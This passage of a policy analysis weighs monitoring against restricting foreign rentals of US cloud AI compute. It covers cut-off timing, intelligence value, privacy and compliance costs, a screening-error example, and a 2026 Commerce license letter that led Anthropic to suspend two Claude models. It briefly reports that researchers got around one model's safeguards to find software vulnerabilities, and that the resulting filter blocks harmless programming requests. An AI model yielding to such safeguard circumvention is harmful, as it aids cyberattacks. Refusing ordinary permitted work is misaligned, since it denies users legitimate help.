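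The interrupted model is worse than the finished one would have been, though perhaps not by much. The full run would have used 1.5 times as much compute, whereas a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much as the last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Seferis and Fist's sources estimate, better methods would make up the difference in less than five months. The loss could be somewhat larger at first, because developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments toward the end of a run, which noticeably improve the model.

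The developer could also finish the run elsewhere. That would take 300,000 chip-days (10,000 chips for 30 days), or 400 days with 750 H100s in Malaysia, just under the level that requires a license. With the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia, it would take about two months if they were B200s, but a new rental of that size would now need a license. A cut-off therefore causes a longer delay when other countries restrict access too.

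Cutting off a customer is much more effective against ongoing work. A company that rents chips to run a chatbot needs them every day, and its service slows or stops when it loses them. Research is also ongoing, because each experiment leads to another. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than training or running its public models. A developer that lost its rented chips would keep its current model but struggle to develop the next one.

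Officials also have to act in time. The run in this example would total about 3 × 10^25 operations, too few to trigger the first warning in Egan and Heim's reporting scheme, at 5 × 10^25. The government would need some other reason to intervene, such as a tip about the customer. A developer using 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days would trigger the first warning on day 45. If officials then took a month to decide, they would stop the run on day 75, when it was 83 percent complete.

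Governments would do better to decide whether to allow a large run when the customer places its order, which the scheme's early identity checks might make possible. But a government that approves or rejects large runs before they start is restricting access, even if it calls the system monitoring.

A government could instead require the developer to keep every copy of the model in the data center until officials approved its release. The AI Diffusion Rule came close to this by controlling exports of the largest private models, but BIS has removed that control. Without a similar control, cutting off a customer mainly restricts its future work.

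### Whether a cut-off works only once

Tan describes an argument for saving the cut-off until China's AI becomes more threatening, because the government "can pull this lever only once". On this argument, acting too early would give up future leverage for a small gain.

A provider can suspend an account and restore it the next day, but customers learn from a cut-off. A Chinese developer that lost access to its chips in the middle of a run would probably keep backup capacity elsewhere and put more work into using Chinese chips, so a second cut-off would hurt it less.

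Restrictions on chip sales seem to have made the Chinese government more determined to do without American chips, but Chinese companies still want them. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that August and opened the way to sales of the much more powerful H200 in January 2026. Tan calls the Chinese government's response to the H200 offer lukewarm, and Tang and Tran report that officials told Chinese companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Yet ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put more than a million H200s in Southeast Asia.

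Waiting also weakens the threat of a cut-off, because Chinese chips are improving. Tang and Tran warn that monitoring can speed this up, because stricter checks raise a country's fears of spying and give it another reason to rely on its own compute. Each new condition may therefore shorten the time that American companies have any influence.

Washington can also gain some leverage by threatening restrictions it never imposes. Tan suggests that passing the Remote Access Security Act could help win concessions even if BIS issued no rules under it. But a threat to cut off domestic cloud services works only on customers that use them, and most known rentals by Chinese customers are in Southeast Asia.

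### What the intelligence is worth

Tan calls the value of intelligence from Chinese cloud use an open question, and public evidence does little to settle it. None of the advocates of monitoring cites a case in which the US government learned something important about Chinese AI from cloud records. Agencies would keep such a success secret, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that there have been none.

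The government's behavior offers slightly better evidence. BIS didn't start listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely until 2026, after years in which the practice was legal and some of the providers were American. Either intelligence agencies hadn't collected this information or they hadn't given BIS what it needed. Either way, access to Chinese customers had not by itself produced a useful overall picture.

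Governments could still answer some important questions with routine reports based on billing records. Outside estimates of China's total compute differ by a factor of more than three, and a count of domestic rentals would narrow the uncertainty about one part of that total. Heim and Egan also wanted BIS to know if a company from a country of concern ordered a record amount of compute, so that BIS could intervene.

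Reports from cloud providers are less useful for judging what a model can do, because many Chinese developers publish their models and American researchers can test them directly. The reports would add the most when a developer keeps its model private or when officials want to know about a large training run months before the model is released. An agency would need the customer's content to learn about the training data or methods. Tan notes that providers are technically able to monitor this content, though confidential computing limits this.

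Monitoring also produces less valuable intelligence if the people being monitored know about it. A company can do its ordinary work in Virginia and its most sensitive work in Shanghai, so that American officials get an accurate record of only the ordinary work.

### Mixed designs

Most proposals combine monitoring with some restriction. Heim and Egan would monitor every customer using more than 10^26 operations but refuse that much compute only to organizations on the Entity List, at least until new models proved dangerous. They expected officials to learn of such dangers early because the October 2023 executive order required American developers to report the results of their safety tests. That order is no longer in force, so officials would now need another dependable source of warning.

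This design works well if the dangerous customers are few and already on the list, and if providers can trace who owns each company. It works badly if an ordinary company trains a model and hands it to the military. Tang and Tran say that China's policy of fusing military and civilian technology makes it hard to tell civilian users from military ones.

Customers can also split their work to stay below the threshold. Several experts in Tang and Tran's working group thought that if a developer could spread a job over ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. To catch a job of 10^26 operations, providers would then have to report anyone who used about 3,250 H100s for 90 days.

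Tan suggests a similar combination, with strict checks on companies known to be on the Entity List or tied to it, and audits of any customer that passes a compute threshold. BIS would examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. This would suit an agency with few staff, and Tan cites government audits that found BIS already stretched thin by its work on hardware exports.

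Tang and Tran's working group also discussed a "tiered cloud", with stricter checks and location limits for the newest chips and easier access to older ones. Providers could apply these tiers easily, since they know which chips they rent out. But a customer can make up for using older chips by renting more of them. For example, about 23,000 H100s have the same total TPP as 10,000 B200s. The tiers would work best with a limit on each customer's total compute.

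A different approach is to restrict renting compute abroad and monitor it at home. The United States does not yet monitor domestic rentals, but it has restricted rentals abroad with the November 2026 rule. BIS describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries.

This would work only if Chinese companies were willing to rent in the United States, American providers had room for them, and the government had a clear power to stop a rental. Tang and Tran's working group thought it "quite doable" to set conditions on access to data centers abroad, because BIS can attach them to the export of the chips. The group found the legal position of American data centers more complicated. BIS therefore has the least authority in the place where this design relies most on the ability to cut customers off.

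Premises 4 and 5 are also in tension. Restrictions abroad support premise 4 by making Chinese companies more likely to rent in the United States. But they do this by removing the alternatives, and a ban would stop a customer who has no alternatives. In 2024 CSET could argue that a refused customer would go to a foreign provider. The better the foreign restrictions work, the less that argument applies, and the more the case for monitoring depends on the value of the intelligence and the leverage.

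A cap on the total compute that all Chinese companies together may rent in the United States might be a better compromise than an outright ban. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that export rules should aim to keep America's total compute ahead, instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. Under a cloud cap based on the same idea, providers would report each rental, and the government would refuse new ones once the total reached the limit. Chinese companies would get less compute than under monitoring alone, and officials would still learn about the rentals they allowed. Congress would probably have to give BIS the power to do this, and providers would have to trace who owns their customers to know which rentals to count.

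## Benign foreign use, and what monitoring or restriction costs it

Rules meant for a few Chinese developers also affect foreign customers that no security agency worries about. Monitoring can cost these customers money and reduce their privacy, and restriction can cut off their access to the service.

### Three tests of benign use

A foreign customer's use of the cloud is benign if it poses no security concern to the monitoring country. Officials rarely know enough to apply that definition, so they judge by who the customer is, what the computing is for, or how much computing the customer uses. The same customer can seem benign by one of these criteria and not by another.

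| Customer | Who it is | What the compute is for | How much it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese university renting one server | Suspect if every Chinese organization counts, harmless if only blacklisted ones do | Unknown | Harmless |
| A European hospital training a model on DNA | Harmless | Harmless | Suspect, if biological models have a low threshold |
| A Chinese retailer running a recommender system on 2,000 H100s | Suspect | Harmless | Suspect |

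In a real example of the first case, Shenzhen University rented one server from Amazon for a month for $28,000. That is far too little computing power to train a leading model. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes the university as linked to the Chinese government and treats the rental as a failure of oversight, but most Chinese universities have such links.

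The hospital could reach the revoked executive order's threshold for biological models with relatively little compute. Renting 33 H100s for 90 days could be enough, and would cost about $356,000.

The retailer's 2,000 chips are more than two and a half times the level at which BIS requires a license abroad, although BIS exempts recommender systems. Someone who wants to slow Chinese AI in general might still object because the retailer could spend its added profits on more advanced models, but by that reasoning hardly any large Chinese use is benign.

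Providers can measure how much compute a customer uses, but this is a poor indicator of harm. The customer's purpose is the best indicator, but providers can't verify it. A sensible rule would use the amount of compute to select customers for review, and would require that their identity and purpose be considered before anyone cuts off their service.

### What foreign customers use American clouds for

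Most cloud computing is unrelated to training AI models. Tan lists video games, financial simulations, video streaming, business storage and ordinary software as other uses, and says customers worldwide spend hundreds of billions of dollars on cloud services.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of foreign use that involves advanced AI chips. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that most cloud use probably did not involve them. They also cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and said only a minority of these housed AI chips. The AI share has grown since then, but few customers do very large training runs even now. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organizations working at the scale of 10^26 operations.

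A rule that applies only to large rentals of AI chips would therefore affect almost no foreign customers. The 2024 proposed rule was much broader, because its identity checks covered infrastructure as a service of any size. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, argued that the proposal's definition of these services could include blog-hosting platforms. Commerce said the definition included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers.

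### What monitoring costs

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers* that Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal. Civil-liberties groups focused on the personal data that providers would have to store. Providers would have had to keep each foreign customer's identity and login records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

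Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) called the proposed know-your-customer requirements disproportionate because they applied to all foreign customers regardless of risk. It also warned that the records would attract the kind of hackers Commerce wanted to stop, and that keeping them could conflict with European law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they aren't using. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) added that governments would probably order providers to hand the records over, and warned of harm to civil society organizations around the world.

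Americans would have lost some privacy too. Few documents prove that someone is a US citizen or permanent resident. The Center for Democracy & Technology listed a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. A driver's license isn't enough, because foreign visitors can get one. Providers would probably have kept copies of customers' documents, including those of journalists and dissidents, to show auditors.

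These are strong objections to checking everyone, but they matter much less for a rule about large AI rentals, because someone who rents 1,000 H100s is almost always acting for a company.

The cost of compliance also depends on how many customers a provider has to check. Commerce's estimate in the Federal Register (2024) ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million. The range is wide partly because the low figure covers a core group of providers, while the high one covers whole industries that resell their services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said Commerce assumed that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and contrasted this with a 2022 survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each customer review.

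A bank's review probably goes deeper than a check on someone who rents one small server. But $39 wouldn't pay for tracing a customer's ownership through Singapore and the Cayman Islands, as Alibaba's case would have required. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned that the checks would be especially hard on small businesses. Heim and Egan expected the cost of their scheme to be manageable because it would apply only above 10^26 operations. A $4,500 check would add about 0.001% to the cost of a $350 million training run.

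Trade secrets are a more serious problem for large customers. According to BSA (2024), a software trade association, providers would have had to report when a customer's training run was due to start and finish, how many operations it would take, and the customer's training practices and cybersecurity, including any unauthorized access to its model. A European developer could reasonably object to giving the US government its schedule and methods when its main competitors are American. BSA also said providers often didn't have this information.

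*Closing the Remote Access Loop* defends customer checks much as Egan and Heim do, by pointing out that the checks don't reveal private content. This defense is weaker for reports on training runs, which could reveal a developer's secret methods even if nobody opens its files.

Several commenters also thought the training reports would violate the Stored Communications Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the general wording of IEEPA could not override such a specific law. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own compute use to the government, while providers only checked that they had done so. Customers would then know exactly what the government had received, but a dishonest customer could understate its use, and the provider would need legal permission to correct the figure.

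Foreign customers of American providers are already exposed to US intelligence collection under section 702 and to demands for data under the CLOUD Act. A reporting rule would add to this exposure, mostly by giving agencies a list of customers to look at. It could also damage trust. The technology trade association CCIA and ten other groups, including Japanese and German industry bodies, signed a letter raising the concern that customers would see the checks as data collection for law enforcement (CCIA, 2024). That perception could increase tension over the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States.

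Monitoring can also lead providers to refuse service even when no one has ordered them to. BSA noted that the proposal included fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A provider facing such penalties might turn away customers who were hard to check, such as a small company from a country with poor business records.

### What restriction costs

Monitored customers can usually keep working, but if the government or provider refuses a customer, that customer has to find another supplier, use older chips or give up the project. Even a short delay matters to a customer that needs computing now, so BSA asked Commerce to let providers open accounts while still checking identities.

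Suddenly cutting off a customer's access can be worse than refusing it at the start. If a hospital loses its rented chips on day 60 of a 90-day training run, it may also lose access to the patient data and the partly trained model stored beside them. A hospital with nothing to hide might not have downloaded copies in advance. A grace period for retrieving data would help the hospital, but it would also let a customer that is a real concern keep its model, so officials would have to decide case by case.

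The provider also loses about $44 million a year if it turns away customers who rent 1,000 H100s at $5 per chip-hour. Tan warns that barring all foreign customers would cost American companies significant revenue and cause diplomatic friction. Egan (2025) adds in *Global Compute and National Security* that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies, some of which already want AI computing from outside the United States.

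### The license letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, a broad US government restriction quickly affected harmless users. It applied to two finished AI models rather than rented chips, but it involved the same problem of identifying foreign customers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

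On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

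Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the technology, as quoted in Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*.

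| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| June 12 | Commerce required a license for all foreign access, and Anthropic shut off both models |
| June 26 | Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifted the restrictions |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored access to both models |

Anthropic's tests suggested that the cut-off had brought little security benefit, because several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though US government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also cites reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account came from a single source, and Anthropic said the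 government had never raised the issue.

The episode had some lasting drawbacks. To resolve it, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Part of the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the restriction also applied to Canadians and Germans. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. IAPS notes that the letter was unclear about whether it covered remote use of the models or only sending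 them abroad. Anthropic treated it as covering both.

A provider of rented chips would have an easier task, at least with large customers, because it negotiates with them and knows who they are. Good identity records would let it cut off a few companies without affecting the others, so monitoring can make restriction less harmful. But company records wouldn't have been enough to comply with Lutnick's letter, because an American company can have a French engineer, and its cloud provider normally has no reason to know that.

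### European alternatives to American clouds

The cut-off strengthened an existing European effort to depend less on American technology. The European Commission had presented plans for "technological sovereignty" about a week earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico report. The European Parliament was due to debate them on June 16. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that, after the cut-off, a Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

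Companies have been less eager to leave. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU finding that the bloc relies on outside providers for more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In May 2026, the French company Thales agreed to work with Google on a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and Telefónica made a similar deal in Spain. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put AI adoption and performance ahead of full sovereignty.

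How far American law reaches a European cloud service depends on who controls the service. If a European operator runs Google's software on servers Google can't access, Google may have no customer data to hand over, but the US government could still order it to stop supplying updates. A fully European cloud company would avoid that problem, but it would probably still use Nvidia chips, and BIS's November 2026 rule applies to American chips in Europe too.

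European experts disagree about how Europe should secure access to capable AI models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that it can compete, and would instead secure access through contracts backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that Europe lacks the large data centers and power generation it would need to run its own models. Leaving American clouds would therefore be slow and expensive, at least for customers that need a lot of AI compute.

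If harmless European customers did leave, American providers would lose revenue, but American officials would lose little useful information. The greater risk for monitoring is that European providers would grow, and that customers who do pose a concern could later switch to them, outside direct American jurisdiction.

### Screening 100,000 customers

An invented example shows why even an accurate check can flag mostly harmless customers. Suppose American providers have 100,000 foreign customers and 50 of them are of concern. A check catches 95 percent of the 50 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

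50 × 0.95 ≈ 48 correct flags

99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false flags

Only about one flag in 22 is correct. The check is fairly good, but harmless customers outnumber the others by almost 2,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false flags.

A compute threshold removes most harmless customers before the check begins. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 customers rent more than 750 H100s, and 20 of those customers are of concern. Suppose also that only ten customers reach 10^26 operations, and two of them are of concern.

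| Customers checked | Of concern | Correct flags | False flags | Customers of concern missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 50 | 48 | 1,000 | 2 |
| The 200 that rent more than 750 H100s | 20 | 19 | 2 | 31 |
| The 10 that reach 10^26 operations | 2 | 2 | 0 | 48 |

With the threshold at 750 H100s, about nine in ten flags are correct. The threshold also makes careful checks affordable, since checking 200 customers at $4,500 each would cost $900,000, while checking all 100,000 would cost $450 million.

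The drawback is that the check misses 31 customers of concern instead of two. Those missed might include a military laboratory with a small specialized model, or a developer that splits its work among several providers. The highest threshold produces almost no false flags but misses nearly all customers of concern. It makes sense only if very large training runs are the main danger.

The improvement also depends on how many of the 200 large customers are of concern. If only two were, the check would produce about two correct flags and two false ones. A 95 percent detection rate is also optimistic when customers of concern are trying to hide. If the check caught only half of them, screening everyone would produce 25 correct flags and still about 1,000 false ones.

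Restriction needs a more accurate check than monitoring does because its false flags do more harm. If a check wrongly flagged 1,000 harmless customers, monitoring would send officials reports about them, while a rule that automatically ended service after a flag would cut off their computing.

### Safeguards for harmless customers

A compute threshold protects more harmless customers than any other safeguard, because most of them use far less compute than the threshold. BSA acknowledged that a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover some harmless projects and miss powerful smaller models, but preferred it to the proposal's definition of a dangerous model, which covered models with "potential capabilities that could be used" for malicious cyber activity. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought this definition could cover almost any large model, even one that only generated text and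 pictures.

A threshold helps the hospital and the retailer less, since both use enough compute to attract attention. CCIA and its co-signers suggested limiting the AI reports to customers from countries of concern. This would exempt the European hospital but also give Chinese developers another reason to rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. A provider would still have to check who owned its large customers, even if it reported only a few of them.

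Exemptions are useful when someone can verify the reason for them. That is hard when the reason is the customer's purpose, such as building a recommender system. BSA wanted providers with recognized cybersecurity certificates to qualify for Commerce's proposed exemption from identity checks. For monitoring compute, a better rule would excuse those providers from checking small customers but still require them to identify large ones.

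Mistakes will remain, so customers need a way to challenge them. BSA asked for deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal when Commerce refused a provider's exemption. A customer that loses service needs the same protections. A second review would help a great deal. In the screening example, if reviewers cleared 95 percent of the false flags and kept 95 percent of the correct ones, about 50 harmless customers would remain on the list, along with 45 of concern. The result would be worse if the reviewers relied on the same misleading ownership records as the first check.

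The review also has to be quick. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, a fifth of a 90-day training run. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license but gave no reasons that Anthropic could contest. Hoefer contrasts such private orders with public rulemaking, in which affected companies can comment before a rule takes effect. Emergency action may sometimes be necessary, but the government could still promptly give the company its reasons and let the order expire unless an independent reviewer renewed it.

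Limits on how long providers keep data involve a harder trade-off. BSA wanted to cut the retention period from two years to 90 days. That would reduce the harm from a data breach, but investigators might have records of only one training run, and a developer could stay below the threshold in every 90-day window by working slowly. Different records could have different limits. A provider could destroy passport copies as soon as it had verified a customer, as the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed for Americans, but keep monthly totals of large customers' chip-hours for two years.

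The law should also restrict how the government uses the reports. Officials could use a list of foreign companies' training runs in trade negotiations, or pass it to American competitors. Congress could allow only named agencies to see the list, limit its use to specified security purposes and require a log of every search. Foreign customers would still have to trust the US government to follow those rules. Egan recommends privacy-preserving technology as a partial answer to such concerns, since a provider can't hand over content it is technically unable to read.
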